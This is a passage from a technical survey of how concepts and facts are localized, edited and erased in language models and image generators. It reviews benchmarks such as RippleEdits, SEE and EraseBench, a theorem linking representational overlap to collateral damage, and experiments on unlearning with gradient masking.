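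Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, check a learned direction by comparing its effect with that of copying the whole activation at the same place. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the answer the other way. DAS directions often exceed the whole, and most of the excess disappeared when only the training objective was changed so that it no longer rewarded ever larger effects. By this standard, even Makelov and colleagues' successful direction looks somewhat inflated, because its effect was 140.7%, while copying the entire residual stream at that point gave 123.6%.

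Intervening on a direction can control a model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce it. Erasing the direction may then leave intact the computation the model normally uses. If the concept still appears in the model's outputs in that case, the edit never removed it, so its appearance doesn't count as recovery.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

LEACE needs examples labelled with the concept and applies the same linear formula to every input. Sparse autoencoders, which PISCES relies on, learn features without labels and can break down activations as well as weights. Researchers can therefore ablate a feature in the activations by subtracting m · w, where w is the feature's direction and m is its strength on the current input. When the feature is inactive, m is zero and the activation doesn't change. A feature is a more selective unit of localization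 than a direction alone because the autoencoder also determines when the feature is present. In principle, ablating a feature could spare related concepts that don't activate it.

However, ablation has no guarantee like LEACE's, and the features may not match the concepts a researcher wants to erase. In the two-attribute example, an autoencoder with four features could use one for each value of Z and one for each value of Y. Every input would activate two features, each with strength 1. The autoencoder could instead use one feature for each combination of Z and Y, and every input would activate a single feature with strength √2 (about 1.41). A penalty on total strength, a common way to encourage sparsity, favours the second solution because its total is 1.41 rather than 2.

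No feature then represents Z alone. Ablating the two features that represent the cases where Z is +1 moves those inputs to (0, 0) and leaves the others at (−1, −1) and (−1, +1). Although the autoencoder reconstructed every input exactly, this erasure leaves Z perfectly recoverable from the first coordinate and loses Y whenever Z was +1.

Real autoencoders also make reconstruction errors. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that their reconstructions, like the activations produced by patching and DAS, often differ from the model's normal activations. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction may therefore change the model's behaviour even before anyone ablates a feature. Subtracting the feature from the original activation avoids this error, though the result may still be unusual. The same paper tests methods for detecting misleading interventions by giving a model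 extra pathways that have no effect on its benchmark prompts. Researchers then know which interventions work through an artificial route, much as they know which weights learned a fact they planted.

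## Which related facts ought to change after an edit

Harm to a related concept counts against localization only if the concept should have survived the edit. Suppose a researcher edits a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. Other facts can be related to the edited one in three ways:

| Relation to "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" | Example | After moving the tower to Rome | After deleting its location |
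|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact implies it | The Eiffel Tower is in France | Should change to Italy | Should go, unless other facts also imply it |
| It implies the edited fact | The Eiffel Tower stands on the Champ de Mars | Should change, or the model's answers will conflict | Should go only if nobody should be able to deduce the location |
| It merely resembles the edited fact | The Louvre is in Paris | Should stay | Should stay |

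Here, an edit "implies" whatever follows from it when combined with other things the model has learned, such as that Paris is in France. The edit is incomplete if the model still places the tower in France, and it has caused collateral damage if the model also moves the Louvre to Rome.

### RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built RippleEdits, which *ChainEdit* (2025) describes as the first systematic test of both the changes an edit requires and its side effects. It contains 4,000 edits based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. Half of them add recent facts, and the other half replace older facts with false ones. One example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and six kinds of question test the result:

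- *Logical consequences.* Prince should also become Nicholas's sibling.
- *Facts reached through the new answer.* The professions of Prince's siblings should now include Nicholas's.
- *Facts about someone else that depend on the edit.* Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so the siblings of its founder should now include Nicholas.
- *Other names.* The edit should also hold for "Prince Roger Nelson".
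- *Other answers to the same question.* Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sibling.
- *Other facts about the subject.* Prince's mother should stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on their own prompt, and only questions for which the model already had the necessary facts. Methods that change weights averaged between 38% and 66% across the six kinds. Other names caused little trouble, with at least 87% correct in every setting. GPT-2 did much worse on four of the other kinds. (MEND trains a separate network to turn an ordinary fine-tuning step into a more local edit.)

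| Kind of question | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the subject (should stay) | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |
| Logical consequences (should change) | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Facts reached through the new answer (should change) | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Facts about someone else (should change) | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |

Only the first row measures damage. After a ROME edit, the model lost well over half of the other facts it knew about the same subject. The CounterFact tests suggested much less damage, but they use questions about similar subjects and compare only the probabilities of two answers. Because ROME acts at the end of the subject's name, before the model has processed the question, editing the fact about Prince's siblings can affect the model's answer to any question about Prince.

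The other three rows measure changes that should have happened but didn't. An edit's failure to update a logical consequence is no evidence against localization, and could even result from it. If a model stores "Prince's sibling is Nicholas" and "Nicholas's sibling is Prince" in different weights, a perfectly precise edit to the first will leave the second unchanged.

In samples of 200 failures, edited models gave their original answer at most 32% of the time. After ROME edited LLaMA, 20.5% of failures were the original answer, 45% were responses like "unknown", and 34.5% were wrong or unrelated answers. Many required changes therefore failed because the edit disrupted the model's answers rather than leaving them unchanged.

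Leaving the weights alone and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, gave the best results. In LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. The model could evidently infer many consequences of a fact in its prompt, so its failures after a ROME edit came largely from how ROME had written the fact into the weights. Logical consequences remained hard even with the fact in the prompt. GPT-3 got only about a third of them right for recent facts and for edits to popular subjects. *ChainEdit*, which tries to apply such consequences using logical rules, still calls them the most challenging category.

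### Superficial unlearning

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *FaithUn*, extend this kind of test to unlearning. They represent each question by the set of facts needed to answer it. Suppose a model could answer some question outside the forget set before unlearning. They call the unlearning superficial if either of these is true afterwards:

1. The question shares a fact with the forget set, and the model still answers it correctly.
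2. The question shares no fact with the forget set, and the model no longer answers it correctly.

If the forget set contains Tom Cruise's citizenship, the model should no longer be able to name the continent of the country he is a citizen of. It should still identify Andy Warhol as American, even though Cruise is American too.

In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on multiple-choice questions with three options, and stopped each method once accuracy on the forget set had fallen to about a third, the level of guessing. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the forget-set answers less likely, lowered accuracy on unrelated questions with the same answer from 79.6% to 37.2%. When training on the retain set was added, accuracy on these questions fell only to 66.5%. With Yang and colleagues' method, KLUE, it fell only to 74.7%. KLUE updates only the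 5% of MLP neurons that contribute most to the answer. It first subtracts what each neuron contributes when the same answer follows an unrelated question, to avoid choosing neurons that promote "U.S.A." whatever the question.

For questions that need several facts, such as the one about Cruise's continent, their score is

score = 50 + (accuracy on questions that should survive − accuracy on questions that should not) / 2.

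A model that treats the two groups alike scores 50. The original model scored 48.7, gradient ascent with a retain set scored 53.2, and KLUE scored 58.2. These scores correspond to gaps between the groups of about −3, 6 and 16 points, so even the best method was only moderately selective. Choosing neurons at random made superficial unlearning worse, so the choice of weights mattered in this test.

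The definition covers facts that depend on the erased one but not facts from which someone could deduce it. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the model must lose the fact that Elizabeth II is the mother of Charles III but keep the fact that she is the mother of Prince Andrew. They count it as a mistake when gradient ascent erases the fact about Andrew too. But if the model retains that fact and the fact that Charles and Andrew are brothers, someone can deduce from them who Charles's mother is. Someone who wants to prevent this deduction would have to count the loss of the fact about Andrew as a success, or also erase the fact that the two are brothers.

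### Rebuilding an erased fact by reasoning

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *UIPE* that models rebuild erased facts from related ones. In their main example, a model that has forgotten that a patient called John has diabetes can still deduce it from the facts that John needs regular insulin and that insulin is a standard treatment for diabetes.

To test this, they invented 12 people with ten attributes each. For every attribute, GPT-4 wrote one question and answer about the target fact and another about a related fact. Wang, Zhang and colleagues then made three versions of LLaMA-2-7B:

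| Version | Trained on | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target and related facts | Target facts |
| 2 | Target facts | Target facts |
| 3 | Target and related facts | Target and related facts |

Version 1 forgot the target facts less thoroughly than the other two versions, judging by how closely its answers matched the originals. The paper concludes that Version 1 was reconstructing those facts from the related ones.

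The result fits that explanation, but it doesn't show that the model reasoned. Wang, Zhang and colleagues say that training on a fact and training on a related one tend to change the weights in similar directions. Learning the related facts could therefore have strengthened the target facts directly, and unlearning them could have weakened the target facts directly. Their description of the data also says that the related facts can be inferred from the target facts, whereas reconstruction requires the reverse. A fourth version, trained only on the related facts, would have helped, because comparing its accuracy on the target questions with an untrained model's would show how much a model could deduce without having seen the answers.

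If the model infers an erased fact from other facts, that isn't evidence that the edit missed the weights that stored it. Suppose an eraser finds every weight that holds "John has diabetes" and restores it to the value it would have had without that sentence. The model would still contain the fact about insulin and could infer the diabetes from it. A model never trained on the sentence could do the same, so this erasure counts as removal. Deduction can therefore bring back a concept erased in the right place, although the argument from recovery in the opening section assumed that only relearning could.

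It would still be a failure for John, who wants his diagnosis to stay private. Several methods therefore aim to remove the supporting facts as well. *UIPE* moves the weights further in the direction in which unlearning has already moved them. If that movement has length |v|, the part that lies along the direction for a related fact is

|v| × (cosine similarity between the two directions),

so a longer movement also removes more of the related fact. The paper reports better unlearning on TOFU and on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. But similarity doesn't distinguish facts that imply the target from facts that merely resemble it, so the same step could also erase the diagnosis of another patient. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) traces unwanted side effects of edits mainly to correlations of this kind inside the model, which may differ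 from what people regard as related.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) chooses the supporting facts more explicitly. It arranges them in a graph and finds the chains of reasoning that lead to the target. It then uses a minimum cut, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain. In John's case, removing either supporting fact would break the chain. Removing the fact about his insulin would erase one detail about one patient, while removing the fact about diabetes treatment would make the model worse at medicine. The paper reports that its method produces much deeper forgetting than methods that target only the fact itself, and that it preserves the model's usefulness.

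Tests of deep forgetting can fail to distinguish a fact that survived erasure from one that the model deduced. *GONE* (2026) combines answers to paraphrases, reversed questions and questions that need several facts into a single connectivity score. A correct answer to a paraphrase suggests that the erasure was incomplete, but a correct answer that follows from retained facts may not. Scoring each type of question separately and comparing the results with those of a model trained without the target would help distinguish these cases.

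### Why there is no agreed standard

All these tests require someone to say which facts should change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, doubt that this is possible in general. They point out that editing a model's knowledge resembles belief revision, the question of how a rational person should respond to new information, which philosophers have debated for decades without agreeing on an answer.

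An edit can be true in many possible worlds, which makes it hard to say which related facts should change. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The edit doesn't determine how likely a model should be to call Obama American. Edits that deny a fact often have this problem. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be many other possible addresses and little reason to prefer one.

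The right conclusion also depends on what the model already believes, how reliable the source of the new fact is, and merely probable relations between facts. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with RippleEdits, saying it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

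Hase, Hofweber and colleagues therefore built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answer. They trained a small transformer, with 83 million weights, on sentences about 100,000 facts adapted from Wikidata. In this world, some properties make others more likely. Where people studied, for example, affects their occupation:

p(politician) = sum over schools of p(politician | school) × p(person attended that school).

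Suppose 60% of the people who attended school B are politicians, compared with 10% of those who attended school A. If an edit makes it 95% likely that someone went to B and 5% likely that they went to A, the probability that they are a politician should be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.575.

The edits, made with a small LoRA update, always produced the requested answer. Accuracy on facts about other people barely fell, from 92% to 91%. But when an edit should also have changed the answer to another question about the same person, the model answered correctly only 1% of the time. These edits would look precise and free of damage on the usual tests.

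Hase, Hofweber and colleagues note that a larger model might do better. The standard also depends on the invented world's rule that a person's school determines how likely each occupation is. If we learned that Wikidata had listed the wrong school for a real film producer, we would have no reason to stop believing that she was a producer.

### Rings of facts

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, use a simpler world to study how edits cause damage. They arranged its 2,048 entities in three separate circular orders. In each order, the model learns which entities are one to four steps away in each direction, which makes 24 relations in all. A two-layer transformer trained on these facts came to represent the entities in rings that matched the data.

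They then edited facts in one order with ROME, used a second order to specify what the method should preserve, and kept the third for testing. The facts in the third order share entities with the edited fact but do not depend on it, so losing any of them is damage.

The edits distorted the rings and sometimes destroyed them. The distortion grew with the distance between an entity's old and new positions in the ring. Nishi and colleagues call this representation shattering, and propose that it explains why edits harm a model's recall and reasoning more generally. They saw similar effects for the days of the week in pretrained Llama models and in Mamba, a language model with a different architecture.

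Even this world does not always determine the right answers after an edit. Suppose the ring runs 1, 2, 3, 4 and an edit makes 3 the entity that follows 1. Entity 3 now follows both 1 and 2, which no ring allows. Swapping 2 and 3 would repair the ring, and so would moving 2 somewhere else, but the two repairs have different consequences for other facts. Edits that correct a mistake the model made in training avoid this problem, because the original ring supplies every answer. Nishi and colleagues found shattering after both kinds of edit, so it can't be only a side effect of inconsistent edits.

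### Categories and subtypes in pictures

With image generators, the facts that should change are often subtypes of the erased concept. Erasing "vehicle" should also remove cars, and erasing "car" should also remove red cars. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built this rule into a benchmark called SEE. It combines 79 everyday objects from 11 categories with sizes, colours and materials, giving 5,056 prompts. They tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion, generating four pictures per prompt.

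Erasing a category rarely affected its members. After erasing "vehicle", an image classifier still found a vehicle in 92% to 95% of the pictures generated from prompts for particular vehicles, compared with 96% before. In seven of the 11 categories, the detection rate stayed above 80% for every method. Erasure worked better on individual objects but still missed many variants. Detection across the target and its variants fell from 93% to between 23% and 34%. For example, a model that could no longer draw "a bird" could still draw "a red bird".

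This evasion doesn't show that the category remains in the weights that held it before the edit. A model could represent cars, buses and bicycles separately and connect the word "vehicle" to all of them. Removing that connection would then leave the representation of each vehicle intact. Saha and colleagues also found that erasing an object's variants one by one worked better than erasing them all at once.

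Under SEE's rule, erasing "horse" should also remove stallions, but Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues listed stallions among the neighbours that should survive. A picture of a stallion generated after the edit would therefore be evidence of a failed erasure under SEE's rule and of a precise erasure under theirs.

Some of the side effects in SEE look more like damage. Detection of concepts that should have survived fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, and erasing "blue couch" left the models unable to draw a blue chair. The models also applied adjectives to the wrong objects, which Saha and colleagues call attribute leakage. After they erased "bench", a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird. This leakage appeared in 35% of the original model's pictures and in 52% to 61% after erasure. The increase is a real side effect, but it might not mean that the edit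 damaged the concept of a bird, because a model that had never learned what a bench is would also have only the bird to apply "wooden" to.

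## Damage to neighbours and shared representations

If erasing the concept of a horse also ruins a model's pictures of donkeys, the concept may not be localized in the sense of being separable. The damage could also mean that the editing method changed more than it had to.

Researchers who study brain injuries face a similar problem. A patient whose injury impairs vision but spares touch may seem to have lost an area that serves vision alone, but seeing may just be the more fragile ability. In 1955 the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for a second patient, injured somewhere else, with the opposite pattern. Such a pair, known as a double dissociation, is good evidence, but not proof, that the two abilities depend on different areas. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced one in a network that read concrete and abstract words without a separate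 module for either. As McClelland and Lupyan explain in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, the concrete words had more features of meaning, which made them rely more on one set of connections and less on another. Damage to the first set therefore hurt concrete words more, and damage to the second hurt abstract words more. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that such networks generally show only one-way dissociations once researchers exclude the artefacts of very small models and of tasks that differ in how often they occur.

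For horses and donkeys, a double dissociation would require two edits in different places, one that removes only the concept of horses and one that removes only the concept of donkeys. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) also distinguishes localisation, which is whether an ability depends on one area and no other, from dedication, which is whether that area serves only that ability. If an edit meant to erase horses also damages donkeys, that damage is evidence about dedication.

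The answer may depend on how the network is built. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) reports disabling the parts of language models most closely linked to two human language disorders, Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. In OLMo, a dense model, the two kinds of damage soon lowered scores on a clinical test by similar amounts. In OLMoE, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs, the difference between their effects stayed larger.

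### Damage across related concepts

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built EraseBench, a benchmark that measures damage to neighbouring concepts. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion with five methods, then prompted the edited models for images of similar-looking objects (a tiger after erasing "cat"), artists with similar styles, close relatives (a koi after "goldfish"), and the other half of a familiar pair (the moon after "sun").

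Receler, the method with the most complete erasure, also did some of the worst damage. A classifier recognized 92.1% of the pictures of the erased concept's close relatives before erasure and 36.7% afterwards. For similar artists, the figure fell from 69.0% to 22.8%. For familiar pairs, such as the sun and the moon, it fell from 88.5% to 57.5%. The sun and the moon don't look much alike, so damage can follow an association between concepts as well as a resemblance. UCE, which changes the cross-attention weights with a formula instead of further training, barely harmed similar-looking objects (82.7%, down from 85.0%), but the erased object still appeared in 41.8% of the pictures generated from prompts for it, compared with 8.1% after Receler.

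All these scores come from finished pictures, so they can't show how much of the damage was avoidable. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, think much of it was. They argue that many methods remove the visual structure the target shares with other concepts along with its distinctive features, because they treat the two as a single signal. Their method adjusts the direction it removes based on a small set of concepts to keep. They report that it does less damage while erasing the target about as well as other methods.

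### Measuring the overlap

Wang and colleagues argue that no method can avoid the damage completely. Their proof starts with the activation that a prompt produces at one cross-attention layer of the U-Net, halfway through the fifty denoising steps, averaged over the positions in the picture. The activation region of "horse" is the set of all such activations from prompts whose pictures contain a horse. Each region is then enlarged to include every point within a distance ρ of it. The entanglement coefficient, κ, is

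κ = (volume of the enlarged horse region that other concepts' enlarged regions also cover) / (volume of the enlarged horse region).

κ ranges from 0, when the horse region overlaps with no other, to 1, when every part of it also belongs to some other concept.

Volumes in so many dimensions are impractical to compute, so Wang and colleagues estimated κ from samples. They ran the same 50 prompts for each concept, changing only the concept's name. For horse, the estimate was the share of horse activations within ρ of any neighbour's activation, where ρ was the median distance between two horse activations. The estimates were 0.81 for horse, 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.77 for cat and only 0.27 for castle. Castle had six neighbours and horse had seven, but each of castle's neighbours covered at most 12% of its samples. Mares alone covered 78% of the horse samples, and donkeys covered 41%.

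### The bound and its proof

The theorem sets a minimum on how far a thorough erasure must disturb other concepts:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L.

- ε is the highest probability, over all possible prompts, that the edited model will draw the target. Perfect erasure means ε = 0.
- γ is the limit on how far the edit may move the activations for prompts about other concepts, on average. Perfect preservation means γ = 0.
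- L says how sensitive the pictures are to the activations. Moving an activation by a distance d can change the probability of drawing the target by at most L × d.

Wang and colleagues estimated L at about 0.174 from how the pictures changed when they varied the prompts. If an edited model may still draw the target 5% of the time, the bound requires an average movement of at least 4.4 for horse (0.81 × 0.95 / 0.174) and 1.5 for castle. Whenever κ is above zero, ε and γ can't both be zero.

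The proof has four steps:

1. Take a prompt that produced a horse before the edit. The probability of a horse falls from 1 to at most ε, a change of at least 1 − ε.
2. Because the probability changes by at most L for each unit of distance, the prompt's activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L.
3. Other concepts share a fraction κ of the horse region. The proof assumes that at least the same fraction of prompts about other concepts land in the shared part, and that the edit moves those prompts at least as far.
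4. The average movement for prompts about other concepts is therefore at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

### Thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion

Wang and colleagues tested this prediction on thirteen erasure methods in Stable Diffusion v1.4. The table gives percentages for seven of the methods, averaged over the five targets. The last two columns compare the classifier's accuracy before and after erasure.

| Method | Target missing, direct prompts | Target drawn, indirect prompts | Neighbours preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
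|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0 | 58.7 | 100 | 100 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 20.9 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 | 89.1 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

None of the thirteen methods averaged both above 90 on erasure from direct prompts and above 80 on neighbours. TRUST, which fine-tunes only the neurons most associated with the target, came closest with 94.2 and 76.4. Neighbours were damaged more than unrelated concepts under every method, as we would expect if the damage spreads through shared representations.

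STEREO is the most extreme case, but it is a poor example of an unavoidable trade-off, because SLD and RECE produced the target less often from indirect prompts and also preserved about three times as much of the neighbours. The geometry may make some damage unavoidable, but not as much as STEREO caused. (STEREO's reported average of 99.8 looks like a mistake, since its scores for the five targets average 98.5.)

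STEREO's damage did increase with κ. It preserved 31.96% of neighbours for castle, 27.60% for cat, 14.71% for horse, 13.75% for bear and 1.81% for dog. But the damage wasn't proportional to κ. From castle to cat, κ rises by 0.50 and preservation drops by about 4 points, while from cat to dog, κ rises by only 0.12 and preservation drops by about 26 points. For castle, the damage also depended heavily on the method. AdvUnlearn removed every castle under direct prompts and preserved 83.1% of the neighbours, and SEOT removed 98.0% and preserved 98.2%.

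The trend was weaker across five more targets. Averaged over four methods, preservation fell from 65.0% for snake (κ = 0.37) to 58.8% for car (κ = 0.83), with fish, tree and butterfly in between, in that order.

The doubt about whether stallions should survive is a bigger problem for "dog", whose five neighbours (puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever) are all dogs. If erasing "dog" should remove them too, a score of 1.81% is close to perfect. The neighbours of "castle" included palaces and cathedrals, which should survive. So "dog" and "castle", at the two ends of the scale, differ in what the edit should do as well as in κ.

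Snake has the same problem in reverse, because all seven of its neighbours were kinds of snake. ESD scored 97.9 on erasing snake and 81.3 on the neighbours, one of only three individual results reported for Stable Diffusion v1.4 that passed both thresholds. The other two were AdvUnlearn and SEOT on castle. But a model that no longer draws "a snake" and still draws cobras and pythons has arguably not lost the concept.

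### Two other image generators

On SDXL, a later and larger version of Stable Diffusion, Wang and colleagues tested ESD on three targets:

| Target | κ | Target missing, direct prompts | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.65 | 99% | 90.9% |
| Castle | 0.72 | 91% | 85.0% |
| Dog | 0.92 | 77% | 77.1% |

Preservation again fell as κ rose. But cat and castle both passed the two thresholds, while no individual result reported for the older model passed both at those values of κ. Castle's κ was much higher than the 0.27 found in the older model, so the overlap depends on the model as well as the concept.

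FLUX, a newer generator, processes text and image together in joint attention layers and has no comparable layer at which to measure κ. A substitute measure was useless because it found almost complete overlap even between "airplane" and "teapot". In FLUX's text encoder, the usual estimate of κ was zero for all five main targets. ESD still damaged FLUX very selectively, preserving only 35.6% of the neighbours for dog, 37.8% for cat and 40.5% for castle, but at least 95% of the unrelated concepts. Editing one part of a model can evidently damage concepts together even when they are separate in another part.

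Wang and colleagues tested only objects. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports a similar pattern for nudity. STEREO was better than the paper's own method at resisting attempts to bring the concept back, but it did significantly more damage to other content.

### Does the theorem hold?

The experiments show that it is hard to erase a concept thoroughly without damaging related concepts. The theorem makes the stronger claim that this trade-off is unavoidable when the concepts' representations overlap, but several of its assumptions are doubtful.

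Each κ value describes one layer at one denoising step, and κ changes with both. Across six layers, κ ranged from 0.48 to 0.86 for horse and from 0.00 to 0.39 for castle. Castle's κ was 0.27 at step 25 but 0.77 at step 10, about the same as horse's. The ranking of the targets was fairly stable, and Wang and colleagues base their claims on the ranking instead of the exact values, but a ranking doesn't show how much damage is unavoidable.

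Step 2 of the proof requires the activations of every prompt that produced the target to move at the chosen layer. Wang and colleagues found this movement when they erased "horse" with six fine-tuning methods. TRUST, for example, moved the activations of horse prompts by 15.8 on average, those of neighbours by 8.8 and those of unrelated concepts by 3.1. But SEOT, which edits each prompt's text embedding, removed 98% of castles from direct prompts without causing measurable movement at the layer the researchers used to compare targets. An erasure can therefore work without moving the activations the theorem is about, at least at some layers.

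Step 3 has a more serious gap. The proof requires the share of prompts about other concepts that land in the horse region, but κ is a share of the horse region itself. Of the 64 other concepts on the classifier's list, only seven counted as neighbours, and Wang and colleagues found negligible overlap with the rest. Even if every prompt about those seven landed in the horse region, they would make up only 7/64, or 11%, of the prompts about other concepts, far less than 81%. Averaging over the neighbours alone would help, but the proof would still require the share of neighbour prompts, such as those about donkeys, that land in the horse region, whereas κ measures the share of horse prompts that land among the neighbours. These shares can differ a lot. In one comparison of ten concepts on SDXL, κ was 0.72 for horse and 0 for pony.

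The assumption about L also limits which neighbours the proof can cover. It applies to any two prompts, so if a donkey prompt and a horse prompt had the same activation, they would have to be equally likely to produce a horse. With L at 0.174, the activations of a prompt that always produces a horse and one that never does must be at least 1/0.174 ≈ 5.7 apart. The prompts closest to the horse region must therefore often produce horses, as prompts for mares do, and changing those is arguably the purpose of the erasure. A donkey prompt that never produced a horse already meets the standard for thorough erasure, so its activation doesn't have to move.

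Neighbours' activations can also move a lot without the neighbours being damaged. When Wang and colleagues erased "dog" with ESD, the neighbours' activations moved by 235 on average, the most for any of ESD's five targets, but the model preserved 93.5% of the neighbours. Erasing "castle" with STEREO moved the neighbours' activations by only 76, yet the model preserved just 32% of them. A model retrained from scratch without images of horses would have entirely different activations, and so a very large γ, even if it drew donkeys well.

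Wang and colleagues also present a fitted value of L as support for the bound. They assumed that STEREO moved the neighbours by exactly the minimum amount and calculated the implied L for each target. The five values were nearly the same, between 0.0032 and 0.0035. An L chosen this way always satisfies the bound, so the calculation tests only whether movement grows in proportion to κ. It did for STEREO, but four of the five targets have similar values of κ, so the comparison is mostly between castle and the animals. For the other four methods, the implied L varied by 24% to 57%.

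Even STEREO's result depends on mixing two layers, because the movement was measured at a later layer than κ. At that later layer, κ is 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat, which gives an L of 0.0050 for castle and 0.0015 for cat. STEREO also seems very unlikely to have been at the minimum, since AdvUnlearn erased cats more completely, for both direct and indirect prompts, and moved their neighbours less than half as far.

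### Edits that depend on the prompt

The proof assumes that an edit moves every activation in a given region, regardless of which prompt produced it. But an edit could depend on the prompt. Even if a horse prompt and a donkey prompt have the same averaged activation at the layer in question, the edit could move one and not the other if something else in the model distinguishes them. Some such difference must exist, because the original model draws a horse for one prompt and a donkey for the other.

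The difference between a horse and a donkey appears in the finished picture, if not earlier. A filter that blanked out every finished picture of a horse would leave all the activations unchanged, and would harm donkeys only when it mistook one for a horse. The classifier in these experiments recognized 97.0% of pictures of the five targets and mislabelled 0.55% of the others, although a horse is harder to distinguish from a donkey than from a castle. Such a filter would suppress horses without removing anything from the model, but the theorem defines thorough erasure only in terms of the pictures, so suppression satisfies the definition. Overlap at one layer therefore doesn't imply that suppression harms the neighbours.

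This escape is difficult in practice. CPE, one of the thirteen methods, trains gates that are meant to act on the target and spare other concepts. It scored 99.6 on erasure and 71.9 on neighbours. SAFREE, which adapts its filtering to each prompt, scored 91.4 and 64.7. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) combines a gate with limits on which parts of the picture the edit can affect, to spare adjacent concepts. Any such method must recognize every prompt that would produce a horse. A gate that responds only to the word "horse" misses a prompt for a jockey at a racetrack, and one that responds to jockeys may spoil a picture of a jockey on a donkey.

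### Changing the overlap in language models

Horses and castles differ in many ways besides κ, so comparing them can't show that overlap causes the damage. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the target the same and varied the model. They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. The forget set was biology, about 3.7% of the text. The retain set covered culture, geography, history and the sciences unrelated to biology. Medicine, chemistry and earth science formed a third group of adjacent topics, which the unlearning methods never trained on.

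The models differed in how much of their training used selective gradient masking, a technique that directs what a model learns from chosen text into chosen weights. The share of training steps that used it ranged from 0% to 100%, in increments of 20 percentage points. Wybitul and colleagues averaged the final-layer activations for each passage into one vector and measured how far apart the topics were. On all three of their measures, more masking separated biology further from the other topics, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%.

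They then ran three unlearning methods on every model, using no information about how the models had been trained. Two of these, WGA and RMU, also appeared in Lee and colleagues' experiments. The third, WDR, trains a model on the retain set while pushing its weights away from their original values. They made the comparison when each model's prediction loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

With WGA and RMU, the most separated models lost roughly a quarter as much on the retain set as the model trained without masking. With WDR, the unmasked model lost only about 1.3 times as much as the most separated ones, and the error ranges overlapped. Greater separation did not always mean less damage, since under RMU the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones. On the adjacent topics, which are the closest equivalent to donkeys, WGA again did about four times as much damage to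 the unmasked model as to the most separated ones. WDR showed a small difference in the same direction, and RMU showed no clear pattern.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change entanglement alone. Masking also directs biology into one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer, so the models differed in where they stored biology as well as in how far it overlapped with other topics. Storage is the less likely explanation, because knowing which weights held the facts didn't improve erasure in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Wybitul and colleagues also had only one model at each level of masking, and the models didn't all start with the same loss on biology, so a 0.4 rise in that loss may not represent the same amount of forgetting in each. Even so, their results are better evidence that overlap causes damage than a comparison between dogs and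 castles, because the target, the data and the unlearning methods stayed the same.

### What damage shows about storage

The argument from damage assumes that if a model keeps a concept in one place, erasing it there leaves other concepts intact. If "in one place" means separable, this is true almost by definition, and harm to a concept that should have survived is evidence that the erased concept is not separable. But the damage can depend on the erasure method. STEREO's results for castle suggest that castles are badly entangled with palaces and cathedrals, while SEOT's suggest that they are hardly entangled at all. Damage that persists under many different methods is therefore much stronger evidence than damage from one.

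If "localized" means stored in particular weights, a concept can be localized even though erasing it damages other concepts. Davies recounts an example from the psychologist Karl Lashley, who studied brain injuries in rats. The rats lost the ability to distinguish levels of brightness only if the injury was to the area striata. They lost the habit of running a maze if the injury was to that area or to any other of the same size. Destroying the area striata therefore removed both abilities, even though brightness discrimination was localized there.

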